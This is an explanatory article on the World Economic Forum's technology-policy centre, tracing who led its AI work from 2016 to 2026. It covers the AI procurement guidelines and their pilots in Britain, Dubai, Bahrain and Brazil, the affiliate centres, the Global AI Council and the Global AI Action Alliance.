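# The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution: who has led its work on AI, and how

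## The centre and the people who have run it

The World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, opened the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in March 2017 to work on technology policy. The name comes from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, who counts steam power, electricity and computers as the first three industrial revolutions, and the combined economic and social effects of AI, biotechnology, robotics and related technologies as the fourth. The centre worked on AI from the beginning, and over the following years the Forum brought companies, governments, academics and civil society groups into a series of councils and alliances on how to govern it. Neither the Forum nor these bodies can make binding rules, so the people who led the work had to persuade others to take it up. In 2025 the Forum created a separate centre for AI,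 and by early 2026 it had renamed the original one the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation.

Schwab set up the Forum in 1971 as a not-for-profit foundation, according to The Org's *Klaus Schwab*. Besides Davos, it holds smaller meetings around the world, publishes reports and runs projects all year. In *Welcome to the Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article for Fortune, Lashinsky (2016) described the Forum as a convener that brings academics, officials and technologists together with the "global business leaders who pay for its activities". The World Economic Forum (2014) described the core of its business community as its members, 1,000 large international companies. Members that want closer involvement can take up a partnership built around an industry, a region or a global issue. The Forum uses "partner" to mean a company that pays to take part in its work,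 so in technology policy a company can help fund work on the rules for its own products.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance*, a Board of Trustees oversees the Forum, and a Managing Board runs it and reports to the trustees. In the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), the trustees include the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, the president of Singapore, the chief executives of Salesforce and Accenture, and the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The Managing Board has five members. Eight more managing directors rank below it, followed by an Executive Committee, most of whose members head a region, a team or one of the thematic centres, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity, health or energy. A centre often has both a managing director who answers for it and a head who runs it. The Forum's *Leadership and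 Governance* for 2024–2025, for example, lists Gim Huay Neo as the managing director responsible for the Centre for Energy and Materials and Roberto Bocca as its head. Similarly, the person with AI in their title has not always been the most senior person responsible for it.

### Announcement and opening

The Forum announced the San Francisco centre on Monday 10 October 2016. The web address of its press release, *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (World Economic Forum, 2016), contains "2016/01", which suggests January, but the text gives the October date, and Lashinsky's article of 11 October places the event on the Monday. The release also refers to the centre's "opening" that day, but the October event was a launch. The centre opened with the ringing of bells on Friday 24 March 2017, as Cheney (2017) reported the following Monday in *Why the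 World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'*. Workplace Insight (2018) also puts the opening in March 2017.

More than 200 people from companies, government, universities and non-profits were due at the October event. The panel was Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and a Forum trustee; Penny Pritzker, then the US Secretary of Commerce; and executives from the health insurer Kaiser Permanente and the oil company Chevron. It met at the Presidio, a former US Army base near the Golden Gate Bridge, where the centre was also to be based. Lashinsky counted the centre as the Forum's third office outside Geneva, after New York and Beijing.

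The Forum asked the centre to develop a common understanding of new technologies among the people who make, fund, regulate and study them, and to help develop "policy frameworks and norms to govern them". Its subjects were AI and robotics, precision medicine, blockchain, civilian drones, autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, and the place of the individual in a world of big data and connected devices. The Forum also moved some existing projects to the centre, including one on the safety of industrial internet-connected equipment and one on the health of the oceans. AI came first on the list of subjects, but the 2016 plan did not give it a separate budget or head.

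The planned staff was small for so wide a brief. Murat Sönmez, the Forum executive chosen to lead the centre, told Lashinsky that it would have about 60 people within 18 months, half of them Forum employees and half temporary fellows from the local community. In Swissinfo's *WEF launches San Francisco tech policy centre*, he said 50 to 60 people would be working on about ten projects by the end of 2017, or five or six people to a project, with the fellows and other temporary staff coming from industry, academia and government. The loans saved on salaries, and a fellow on loan from a ministry or a company could also take a draft policy back to an organisation that, unlike the Forum, had the power to use it.

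### Murat Sönmez, 2016 to 2021

Sönmez was born in Turkey, studied industrial engineering at Bosphorus University in Istanbul and at Virginia Tech, and started his career in 1989 at Consilium, a Californian company that made automation software for chip factories. According to the Forum's announcement of his hiring, he spent twenty years at TIBCO Software, a Silicon Valley firm whose products analyse business data as it arrives. According to his later Forum biography, he spent the first three of those years at Teknekron Software Systems, which built systems for financial trading, and joined TIBCO's founding team in 1997. His last role at TIBCO was head of worldwide sales, delivery and field operations.

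In August 2014 he joined the Forum as Chief Business Officer, with a seat on the Managing Board. His job was to enlarge the Forum's business communities, spread them across more countries and look after members and partnerships. He still held that title two years later, when the Forum put him in charge of the San Francisco centre. The centre's first head was therefore also responsible for the Forum's relations with the companies that fund it. This was useful to a new office that needed companies to lend it staff and try out its ideas, but it also gave the person overseeing new policy on drones or AI a professional interest in keeping their makers happy.

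Sönmez said the centre was meant to address a gap in officials' knowledge. He told Swissinfo that many of the policies and regulations in force dated from before the internet, and that "Policy-makers don't know what to do." He told Lashinsky that the Forum was turning towards work with more practical impact. He said he liked to think of it as a "do tank" rather than a think tank, though Lashinsky noted that it was better known for talking.

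His diagnosis suits an organisation without legal powers. If governments lack good rules mainly because they do not understand the technology, an office that can bring engineers and regulators together can offer valuable help. It can do much less when officials understand the matter well enough but a company or another government opposes the rule.

Sönmez ran the whole centre, and Kay Firth-Butterfield led its AI programme under him. By January 2018 the Forum was planning affiliate centres with host governments and companies in other countries. Sönmez left in 2021. His Forum profile now features pulseESG, a company that was founded that year and sells software for tracking firms' environmental and social compliance.

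### Jeremy Jurgens

The next head, Jeremy Jurgens, had worked at the Forum since 1999, as chief information officer, chief representative in China, head of the Davos meeting and, like Sönmez, Chief Business Officer. He also designed Strategic Intelligence, the Forum's online platform for mapping global issues. Before that he had worked at Microsoft, the clothing company Patagonia and the Japanese Ministry of Finance. He was on the Managing Board in June 2022. He must have taken over the centre between Sönmez's departure in 2021 and January 2023, when he spoke as its head as the Forum launched a technology centre in Austin, Texas (Arab News, *WEF launches Center for Trustworthy Technology*, 2023).

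He was responsible for more than the centre. According to an earlier version of his official biography, the World Economic Forum's *Jeremy Jurgens*, he was also in charge of the member and partner companies, all of the Forum's industry initiatives, its communities of innovators and young technology firms, its offices in China, India and Japan, and the Centre for Cybersecurity. This was the second time that the head of the technology centre also looked after the Forum's paying companies. Sebastian Buckup, now a managing director with other duties, helped him run the centre for a time as co-head, and oversaw the affiliate centres, the innovator communities and the teams working on "deep tech" (technologies that grow out of scientific research).

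By 2024–2025 the Forum had divided the work further. Jurgens kept the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Centre for Cybersecurity. Another managing director, Kiva Allgood, now oversaw the San Francisco office, where the Fourth Industrial Revolution centre had begun, along with the centres for manufacturing and for cities. AI was still one of the Fourth Industrial Revolution centre's subjects, but Stephan Mergenthaler, a managing director and the Forum's chief technology officer, now also had the title of Head of Artificial Intelligence.

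### Cathy Li and the separate centre for AI

Cathy Li joined the Forum in 2018 from GroupM, the division of the advertising group WPP that buys media space for clients. She had been a partner there and had worked across WPP in London, New York and Beijing on digital strategy, data and analytics, and financial communications. According to an earlier Forum biography, her first projects at the Forum included a coalition on digital safety and an initiative on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting in the early 2020s. She became Head of AI, Data and Metaverse and deputy head of the centre under Jurgens. In that post she ran the AI Governance Alliance, a membership body the Forum set up after the arrival of generative AI.

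She now heads the Centre for AI Excellence and, according to her current biography, the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*, is in charge of the Forum's AI work worldwide, including the alliance, now called the AI Global Alliance. This is a larger job than her last one, but it ranks below the one Sönmez and Jurgens held. Both men sat on the Managing Board, while Li is a senior director and a member of the Executive Committee. Mergenthaler, who oversees the Forum's portfolio of AI initiatives according to Coursera's *Stephan Mergenthaler*, ranks above her but is not on the Managing Board either.

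The reorganisation can be dated only from the Forum's web pages. In June 2025 the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* page still had the old name and listed AI among the centre's fields, alongside climate technology, digital inclusion and quantum technology. By 9 September 2025 the Forum was calling Li head of the Centre for AI Excellence, so it most likely created the AI centre that summer. The old centre's new name was in use by 18 January 2026, when it appeared on the page for a Forum video, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network*. The Forum therefore renamed the old centre in the seven months after June 2025. It may have done so on the same day it created the AI centre or months later.

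The old centre came out of this much smaller. In June 2025 the Forum credited it with 14 global initiatives, more than 400 business partners and more than 500 innovators and young technology firms. The Forum's *Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation* page lists four initiatives, more than 125 business partners and more than 400 innovators. The four initiatives cover robotics and autonomous vehicles, biotechnology, space, and quantum technology. Some of the missing partners may have left with climate technology and digital inclusion, which are also gone from the list. But the centre lost about two-thirds of its business partners, so it had lost the subjects that most companies came for, and AI was surely the largest of those in 2025.

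The network of affiliate centres still uses the name "Fourth Industrial Revolution". One of these, the European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris, is separate from Li's centre, though the two are easy to confuse. It launched in January 2026, and its host is VivaTech, which organises a technology fair.

### Who holds the posts in late 2026

The Forum's annual report of 1 September 2026 and Li's biography in late November both list her as head of the AI centre. Jurgens's position is unclear. The annual report includes him on the Managing Board, and in September his biography still put him in charge of the renamed centre, the Centre for Cybersecurity and the affiliate network. But by July a speakers' agency, HiCue Speakers, was advertising him as a former managing director who had overseen the Forum's technology work "until recently". Its profile, *Jeremy Jurgen*, misspells his surname, which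 casts some doubt on its accuracy, but an agency has good reason to know whether its speaker still has his old job.

Both could be right. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022), also published in September, listed the Managing Board as it stood on 30 June. If the Forum did the same in 2026, the list would still include anyone who left over the summer. Two other documents make it likely that Jurgens has left. The Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026), published in June, has a foreword signed by a different managing director, Maroun Kairouz, although the network was part of Jurgens's remit. And by November Akshay Joshi, the long-standing head of the Centre for Cybersecurity, had become "Senior Director, Centre for Cybersecurity & Frontier Technology", according to the Forum's profile *Akshay Joshi*. That title combines the two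 areas Jurgens ran, so Joshi is the most likely person to be running the old centre now.

The Forum's chair and president also changed over the same period. Schwab resigned as chair in April 2025 after whistleblower allegations and an internal investigation, according to Devex's *Davos post-Schwab* (2026); the trustees later cleared him. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe served as interim chair until August, when the trustees elected Larry Fink of BlackRock and André Hoffmann of Roche as co-chairs. Børge Brende, president since 2017, stepped down in February 2026 after the Forum examined his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The World Economic Forum (2026) said when announcing his exit that outside lawyers had found no concerns beyond those already disclosed. Alois Zwinggi, a Forum executive since 2010, replaced him as interim president and had the full title by July. According to Xinhua's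 *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026), the trustees voted on 4 December 2026 to offer the chair to Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, who is to start in the second half of March 2027.

| Post | Holder | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the centre | Murat Sönmez | 2016–2021 |
| Head of the centre (renamed by January 2026) | Jeremy Jurgens | By January 2023 to 2026; probably left by late 2026 |
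| Head of AI, Data and Metaverse; deputy head of the centre | Cathy Li | Until mid-2025 |
| Head of the Centre for AI Excellence | Cathy Li | Since mid-2025 |
| President of the Forum | Børge Brende | 2017–February 2026 |
| President of the Forum | Alois Zwinggi | Since February 2026, at first as interim |
| Chair of the Forum | Klaus Schwab | Until April 2025 |
| Interim chair | Peter Brabeck-Letmathe | April–August 2025 |
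| Co-chairs | Larry Fink and André Hoffmann | Since August 2025; Lagarde due in March 2027 |

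## How the centre produced AI policy under Kay Firth-Butterfield

Kay Firth-Butterfield ran the centre's AI and machine learning programme from late 2017 until 2023. According to *Orwell expert puts AI ethics on world stage* (2026), a profile in her local Vermont newspaper, the Addison Independent, she started as a human rights barrister in England and became a judge, but missed arguing for clients. After moving to Austin, Texas, she taught human rights and international politics at St. Edward's University and began writing about the possibility of superintelligent AI. On a flight from London in 2014, she happened to sit next to the chief executive of Lucid.ai, a now-defunct AI start-up, and by the end of the flight she had an offer to become its chief AI ethics officer. The newspaper describes this as the first such post in the world. She accepted on condition that she had direct access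 to the board and could attend investor meetings.

While at the Forum, she was also vice-chair of an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. In her first year at the Forum, she told Business Insider (*This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*) that standards set by governments and industry would be a better way to govern AI than legislation because they are quicker to write and easier to change. AI was developing quickly, she said, and the ways of governing it had to keep pace. She added that governments are such large customers that they could use their spending to get companies to follow standards. She thought governments would probably still have to pass laws to protect children, disabled people and the elderly.

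Firth-Butterfield wanted standards to make clear who is legally accountable when AI does harm. The weakness in her argument is that a voluntary standard can only recommend who should be accountable, and a law, court or contract has to settle the question. This made government purchasing attractive, since a ministry can write a standard into a contract without waiting for parliament.

### From a question to a published toolkit

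The centre put this idea into practice in its guidelines for governments buying AI, its best-documented AI project. Work began in November 2018 under the title "Unlocking public sector AI", according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box. Project overview* (2020). The Forum's *Unlocking Public Sector Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project focused on buying AI because officials often knew too little to do it well, so they put off decisions or kept to a few suppliers they already knew. The Forum also hoped that companies which met a government's standards would apply them to their other customers.

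The United Kingdom was the first country to join. It agreed to send an official to San Francisco to help write the guidelines, according to Eurasia Review's *UK Partners With World Economic Forum To Develop First Artificial Intelligence Procurement*. The centre normally worked with governments this way. Workplace Insight compared the fellowships to diplomatic postings. Governments that joined the centre also committed to trying out its policy tools at home, so it had places to test its drafts before they were written.

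Companies also lent people. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) names fellows from the UK's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte, and Salesforce, a software company whose chief executive was a Forum trustee. Splunk, which sells data analysis software, helped the Forum run the workshops. The Forum's *André Hoffmann Fellowship for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* describes a separate route for academics, a two-year post for an early-career researcher, shared between the Forum and a university.

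The account of the drafting in the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* toolkit gives no budget and does not say who paid the fellows. The toolkit says that companies are generally wary of stricter purchasing rules, but that sensible rules could "open new markets for companies" by making officials less nervous about buying. The accompanying workbook, in the version the Forum sent to the US standards agency NIST, has a section based on Splunk's experience. It covers adding AI to a system that an agency already uses, under an existing contract and without a separate AI purchase. The advice is useful because agencies often acquire AI this way, but it also suits a company that already has the contract.

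Drafting the AI procurement guidelines took ten months of workshops and interviews with academics, civil society groups, and purchasing specialists from government and business, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019). The World Economic Forum published a first version on 20 September 2019 and hoped that governments would test it over the next six months. The full toolkit followed in June 2020.

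### What the guidelines ask of a buyer

Officials who follow the guidelines start with a problem and let bidders propose the solution, which need not involve AI. Before inviting bids, they define the public benefit, initially assess the risks, review the relevant law and check that usable data exists. They also decide what data a supplier may see. A team with varied expertise then judges the bids.

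The Forum recommends more scrutiny of a purchase when the data is more sensitive, the people affected are more vulnerable, or humans review the results less. A spam filter needs little scrutiny, while a system that helps to decide matters of policing or child welfare needs testing, ethical review and close control of its data. The workbook adds sample wording for tenders and about 70 points to look for in suppliers' answers, such as which data they used to train the model, when they last tested it, and how they will keep it from drifting from its purpose.

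The UK government published its own version, *Guidelines for AI procurement*, on 8 June 2020. It covers much the same topics in ten "considerations" and fits them to British law and existing government guidance. For example, buyers should avoid "black box" algorithms, whose results their own staff cannot explain, because these can also tie a department to one supplier. The guidelines are for central government departments, though other public bodies "may" follow them. The government officially adopted the guidelines in the sense that it published them under its own name, but departments break no rule by ignoring them.

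In *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, a legal commentary on the September 2019 draft, Sanchez-Graells praised its advice on checking data before a purchase. He thought most of the rest listed problems without helping buyers solve them. For example, the draft told officials to balance a supplier's trade secrets against the public's right to an explanation, when legal scholars were still arguing about how to do that. It also assumed more knowledge of data than most public bodies have. It favoured established firms over the newcomers it was supposed to help, because it asked bidders for examples of earlier projects, with client references. He advised other governments to wait and see before adopting it.

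I think he was right about the trade secrets. No toolkit could have settled that question for a purchasing officer in 2019. The workbook's sample wording supplies some of the practical detail he wanted, but an official still needs enough expertise to judge the answers.

### Trials in Britain, the Gulf and Brazil

In Britain, the Food Standards Agency and the business department tried the guidelines, according to the World Economic Forum's *Pilot* page. Verdict also lists NHSX, then the health service's technology arm. The Forum's page quotes a minister, Caroline Dinenage, urging public bodies around the world to adopt the guidelines. She described their aims but mentioned no results.

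The workbook has a more impressive British case, from the agency that supervises the 23,000 garages carrying out the MOT, the country's roadworthiness test. The agency bought a system that gives each garage a risk score based on how it conducts tests. Examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits halved, and disciplinary action against garages increased. The guidelines had little to do with these results. The agency had not set out to buy AI and learned what AI could do only when the bids came in, so the Forum seems to have compared the purchase with the guidelines afterwards.

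Dubai's electricity and water authority offers better evidence of influence. It had joined the centre as a partner by January 2018, and in October 2019 it held a four-day workshop on the guidelines with the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation. Afterwards it set up a senior committee to check AI tenders against the guidelines. It also created a separate purchasing track for AI, with its own definition of the technology, standard tender documents and a list of pre-approved suppliers. The authority mainly wanted to buy faster, having spent five months choosing a supplier for a chatbot to fetch performance reports for managers. A pre-approved list saves time, but it can exclude the new firms that the guidelines are meant to let in.

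Bahrain agreed to a pilot in July 2019 (Alsop, 2019, *UK and Bahrain pilot AI procurement guidelines across government*). Its digital government agency was buying a careers portal that would use AI to predict labour market trends. An outside legal consultant assessed the planned uses of data before the project started, and a task force from the bodies that owned the data looked for possible bias. The pilot is also one of the few cases that show who paid for what. Bidders built their first prototypes free of charge, and the agency then paid for a full prototype from the highest scorer.

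The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) gives the most detailed account, describing two pilots that the local affiliate centre in Brazil ran in 2021. São Paulo's metro wanted cameras and sensors on its trains to detect worn track, and the Hospital das Clínicas, the largest health complex in Brazil, wanted to connect more than 60 separate computer systems. The metro tried four of the ten guidelines and the hospital three. The metro carried out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the harm a system might do, which the Forum calls the first in Brazil. It also appointed an independent board of specialists to examine the risks. The hospital reorganised its departments and built a new data platform. The Brazilian centre then worked with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups on a purchasing guide that fits Brazilian law.

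Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Forum and the organisations that took part. The Brazilian paper had two lead authors, a fellow on loan from the São Paulo state attorney-general's office and an employee of the Brazilian centre. The heads of the metro and of the hospital's innovation council signed the foreword. They were all well placed to describe what happened, but had reason to present it as a success. Several of the measures the paper proposes for future pilots count activity, such as events held or media reports published, and would not show whether the public got safer AI.

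The same paper contains evidence of a more serious problem for the idea behind the project. Governments build many of their AI tools themselves, and purchasing rules do not cover those tools. A survey of AI tools in US federal agencies found that the agencies had built 84 of them, or 53%, in-house. In Brazil, public bodies had built at least 33 of 44, and another five came from partnerships with universities and research institutions. The Forum acknowledged that it needed more evidence that government purchasing could push the market towards ethical AI, and recommended extending the safeguards to tools that governments build.

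The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 laws, policies and pieces of guidance and found that local government in Britain still had no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. Councils were not the main audience for the 2020 guidelines, so this finding is not a direct judgement of them, but it does show that one good document for central government was far from enough to change public purchasing as a whole.

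### The other toolkits

The centre also wrote for companies. Firth-Butterfield told Vanian (2019), in *World Economic Forum Wants to Help Companies Avoid the Pitfalls*, that many boards had to make decisions about AI without understanding it. At Davos in January 2019, her team announced a toolkit for directors. The team collected comments from companies and AI experts and planned to publish the toolkit at Davos a year later. The toolkit would give directors questions to ask their managers and encourage companies to set up AI ethics councils. Senior executives then asked for their own toolkit, which became the next project.

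The centre had no equivalent of a government contract when it advised boards, so they could choose whether to follow its advice. Its other work included a company self-assessment guide produced with Singapore, a framework for police use of facial recognition, and a project on smart toys, which Firth-Butterfield later drew on for her book.

### The affiliate centres

While fellows brought their governments' knowledge to San Francisco, affiliate centres did the work in the countries themselves. Each centre's host provides the institution, and the Forum contributes its name, its toolkits and contact with the other centres. The hosts vary widely. Azerbaijan's centre sits under the economy ministry and has its legal basis in a presidential decree of January 2021, according to the Forum's map of the network. In 2022, the executive committee of Brazil's centre had the state of São Paulo's economic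 development department as president and a medical technology trade association as vice-president. Federal ministries, Meta, Qualcomm and AstraZeneca also had seats.

This made the affiliates useful test sites. They knew local law, and their committees included people who could offer a metro or a hospital for a trial. By 2022 the purchasing toolkit was one of the projects affiliates had copied most, and the centres in Israel and Japan were looking at it. But not every plan led to a trial. The Forum named Colombia as a pilot country in 2020 but left it out of its 2022 list of countries with completed pilots.

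The first affiliate centres were in Asia. Brazil, Denmark and the United Arab Emirates joined the wider network in June 2018 and agreed to design new policies with companies and researchers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). The World Economic Forum (2019) announced that by January 2019 the network had more than 100 member organisations, including the governments of five G7 countries. Governments could join before opening a centre, as Azerbaijan did; it was already a partner that month, two years before the decree that set up its centre. The World Economic Forum's *4IR Network 2024-2025 Impact Report* (2026) shows centres in Rwanda, Qatar, Oman, Malaysia, Serbia and the Colombian city of Medellín, among other places, and one in Berlin that specialises in government technology.

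In January 2026 the Forum announced five more. Onyeagoro (2026), in *World Economic Forum Expands Fourth Industrial Revolution Network with Five New Centres*, gives their subjects:

| Centre | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| European Centre for AI Excellence | Paris | Responsible AI innovation and adoption |
| Centre for AI-Driven Innovation | Imperial College London | AI applications, and their combination with quantum computing and biotechnology |
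| Centre for Frontier Technologies | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Quantum technology, robotics and space |
| Centre for Intelligent Future | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, United Arab Emirates | AI research and infrastructure |
| Centre for Energy and Cyber Resilience | Andhra Pradesh, India | Green energy, cybersecurity and workforce training |

The Indian centre is a partnership with the state government, according to Business Report (2026). The new centres still have policy work to do, but their subjects are more about developing technology and getting people to use it. The governments that joined in 2018 signed up mainly to write and test rules.

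### Firth-Butterfield after the Forum

Firth-Butterfield left in 2023 for the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, the affiliate the Forum had launched in Austin that January. Her biography on the OECD's AI website omits that job and lists her as chief executive of Good Tech Advisory, a consultancy on responsible AI. Her book *Co-existing with AI*, published in January 2026, follows Shakespeare's seven ages of man, from AI toys for small children to robots that care for the old. In the same month she gave evidence on AI and human rights to a committee of the British parliament, and at Davos she won a New York Times debate, arguing against the claim that AI will succeed where humans have failed.

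Firth-Butterfield has become warier of leaving companies to govern themselves. In 2018 she counted the absence of formal rules as an advantage, because standards could move faster. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2026, she said that the lack of regulation was making things harder for companies, which have to work out the risks on their own, and that people were increasingly suing over negligent use of AI. She also called for a new Geneva Convention to cover autonomous weapons. She did not present any of this as a change of mind, and her main advice to companies was still to train their staff and set their own limits on AI agents.

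## The Global AI Council and the Global AI Action Alliance

Fellows and project staff wrote the centre's toolkits. The centre set up the Global AI Council to advise them and to involve people senior enough to change what a company or ministry does. It later added the Global AI Action Alliance, a larger body whose members were supposed to put existing AI principles into practice. Firth-Butterfield, as the Forum's head of AI, was involved in launching both.

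### The Council and its members

The Forum named a Global AI Council in January 2018, alongside councils for blockchain and the internet of things, according to Workplace Insight's *World Economic Forum announces expanded global network to shape policy* (2018). It announced the Council again at Davos on 23 January 2019, this time with two co-chairs, as Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes "A.I. Council"* (2019) reported. The co-chairs were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and used to run Google's business in China. The Council first met in San Francisco on 29 May 2019, together with five other councils, which covered blockchain, drones, the internet of things, precision medicine and urban transport. The six councils had more than 200 members in total.

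The Blockchain, a news site, republished the Forum's press release, which lists the same four tasks for all six councils: sharing experience of regulation between countries, finding and closing "governance gaps" (areas where a technology lacks well-defined rules), working towards a common view of good policy, and advising the centre on its projects. Under the 2018 plan, members would also have been "early adopters and ambassadors" who tried out the centre's policies themselves. The 2019 list left out this task, the one that would have tested whether members were willing to change their own practices.

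Press reports list different members. Pandaily's list, from January 2019, includes Theresa May, then the British prime minister; ministers from Canada and South Africa; the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li; Pony Ma, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Tencent; and executives from Salesforce and Accenture. In May, a Forum spokesperson gave VentureBeat a list with none of these names. It included IBM, the Canadian AI company Element AI, the IEEE, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies), and ministers from the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates. The Forum's release named only the co-chairs and promised a full list at its summer meeting in Dalian, China.

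The May list is more reliable because it came from the Forum on the day the Council first met. Pandaily may have listed people the Forum had invited or hoped to recruit. VentureBeat later listed Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, as a member of the AI Council, but according to the Forum's release he co-chaired the council on urban transport. Other sources confirm a few more members, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Simon Greenman, who co-founded a small British consultancy.

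### Keeping Americans and Chinese talking

The choice of an American and a Chinese co-chair reflected the Council's biggest ambition, which was to find common ground between the United States, China and other countries. Knight wrote in *Can the world's great powers agree on rules of the road*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that the Forum had clearly designed the effort for this purpose. The US government was then in a dispute with the Chinese company Huawei, and many officials saw AI as a contest between nations. The European Union had published ethical guidelines in April 2019, and 42 countries had signed up to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, a week before the Council met. China is not an OECD member, so a council with prominent Chinese members could add to these efforts.

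Firth-Butterfield told Knight that the Forum acted as "an impartial international organization". Jack Clark, who attended for OpenAI, expected that people from different cultures would struggle to agree on which values to build into AI, but thought it was plainly good for them to meet and talk. Knight named surveillance as a likely point of conflict. Civil rights groups in the United States were campaigning against face recognition and some cities had restricted it, while the technology met little resistance in China.

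The Council was better suited to conversation than to settling such a conflict. Smith and Lee did not speak for their governments, and none of the ministers on the spokesperson's list came from the United States or China. Business people and academics from the two countries could stay in touch through the Council and perhaps explain each other's thinking at home.

### The study of economic futures

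Firth-Butterfield expected the Council to concentrate on three issues: how AI would affect work, how AI research could help emerging countries, and which specific uses of AI would appear. The first became the subject of the Council's best-documented project. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) says that Russell and another Council member, Charles-Edouard Bouée, launched it in April 2020. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), ran the first online workshop with the Council, according to its *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended up to $50,000 for the Forum to hold a Council workshop.

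More than 150 people took part in the workshops and interviews, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the science fiction writer Ken Liu. They discussed what a good economy would look like if machines could do essentially every task better than people. In a survey published in 2018, AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years. The organisers then interviewed 14 leading economists, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. Russell and the economist Daniel Susskind led the writing of the report, *Positive AI Economic Futures*, which the Forum published on 22 November 2021.

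The participants disagreed about whether people would still need to work. Some thought people freed from jobs would explore, study or volunteer, usually supported by a universal basic income. Others called such an income an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. They expected people to move into work that others want a human to do, such as therapy, tutoring and coaching, a shift that would require very different education. The report gives six possible futures. The table draws on Russell and Susskind's article and on a summary by Catenacci (2022), in *Positive AI Economic Futures*.

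| Future | Main obstacle | Suggested policies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prosperity | A few billionaires could end up owning all the important assets | Redistribution, global taxation, better unemployment insurance |
| Realigned companies | Digital markets concentrate wealth and political power | New ownership structures, updated antitrust policy |
| Flexible labour markets | The people likeliest to lose jobs are often the least able to move to new ones | Retraining in later life, stronger safety nets |
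| Human-centric AI | Tax systems favour automation | Rewards for technology that complements workers, taxes on automation where necessary |
| Fulfilling jobs | AI could bring more surveillance and harsher targets | Stronger unions, more workers on company boards |
| Civic life and human flourishing | Many people find their purpose in work | Universal basic income, possibly with conditions such as education |

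Russell and Susskind wrote that none of the six was clearly achievable or desirable, and that they wanted to start a discussion. The Council had a limited part in the study. Two of its members started the project and the Council helped to hold the workshops, but academics did much of the work, and the Forum's page for the report credits it to "UC Berkeley". The metro and the hospital had tried out the purchasing guidelines, but no organization did the same with the study's results.

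It is not clear when the Council stopped meeting. In November 2021 Russell and Susskind still described Russell and Bouée as members. The Council had probably stopped meeting by June 2023, when the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, but no announcement of its end has been found.

### The Global AI Action Alliance

The Forum launched the Global AI Action Alliance on 28 January 2021, during an online version of the Davos meeting. More than 175 organisations had already proposed ethical principles for AI. In its press release, which Finextra carried as *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible AI*, the Forum welcomed these principles but said there were now so many that the field had become fragmented. The alliance brought together more than 100 companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics to find the best tools for applying such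 principles and help spread them.

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, the president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, co-chaired the steering committee. The foundation is a $1.4 billion philanthropy that funds AI and data projects. The committee's other members included Henrietta Fore, the head of UNICEF, and Sharan Burrow, the general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. The OECD and UNESCO also had seats, according to VentureBeat.

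The foundation funded the alliance with a $500,000 grant, equal to one-eightieth of the $40 million it announced the same day for AI and data science in the public interest. IBM contributed expertise. In a press fact sheet, *Supplemental Information* (2021), IBM promised to share its approach to AI ethics, its structure for reviewing its own projects, and "consulting expertise". This could help a small organisation with no ethics staff, but it also introduced IBM to possible clients. The fact sheet does not specify whether members would pay for the advice.

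The Forum listed nine areas of work:

- teaching leaders in government and industry about AI
- helping legislators in different countries learn from each other
- responsible product design
- a certification mark for responsible AI systems
- reducing bias
- including neglected groups
- using AI to improve access to justice
- using AI to advance the UN's development goals
- preparing citizens for AI

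Four non-profits were to lead or support projects. One of them, the Institute of AI, planned to work with legislators, according to *IoAI announces collaboration with WEF on Global AI Action Alliance*. The alliance also planned a youth council.

Split evenly, the grant came to about $55,000 per area, roughly what Open Philanthropy had offered for a single Council workshop. That would pay for some meetings and a report, but a certification mark costs far more because someone has to write the tests, run them and check that certified systems still pass after an update.

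Dhar told Cheney (2021), in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, that he would judge the alliance's success partly by whether members developed concrete projects together in the first year. It is unclear whether they did. The launch received plenty of coverage, but evidence of results is hard to find, and the press release gave no deadlines for any of the nine areas.

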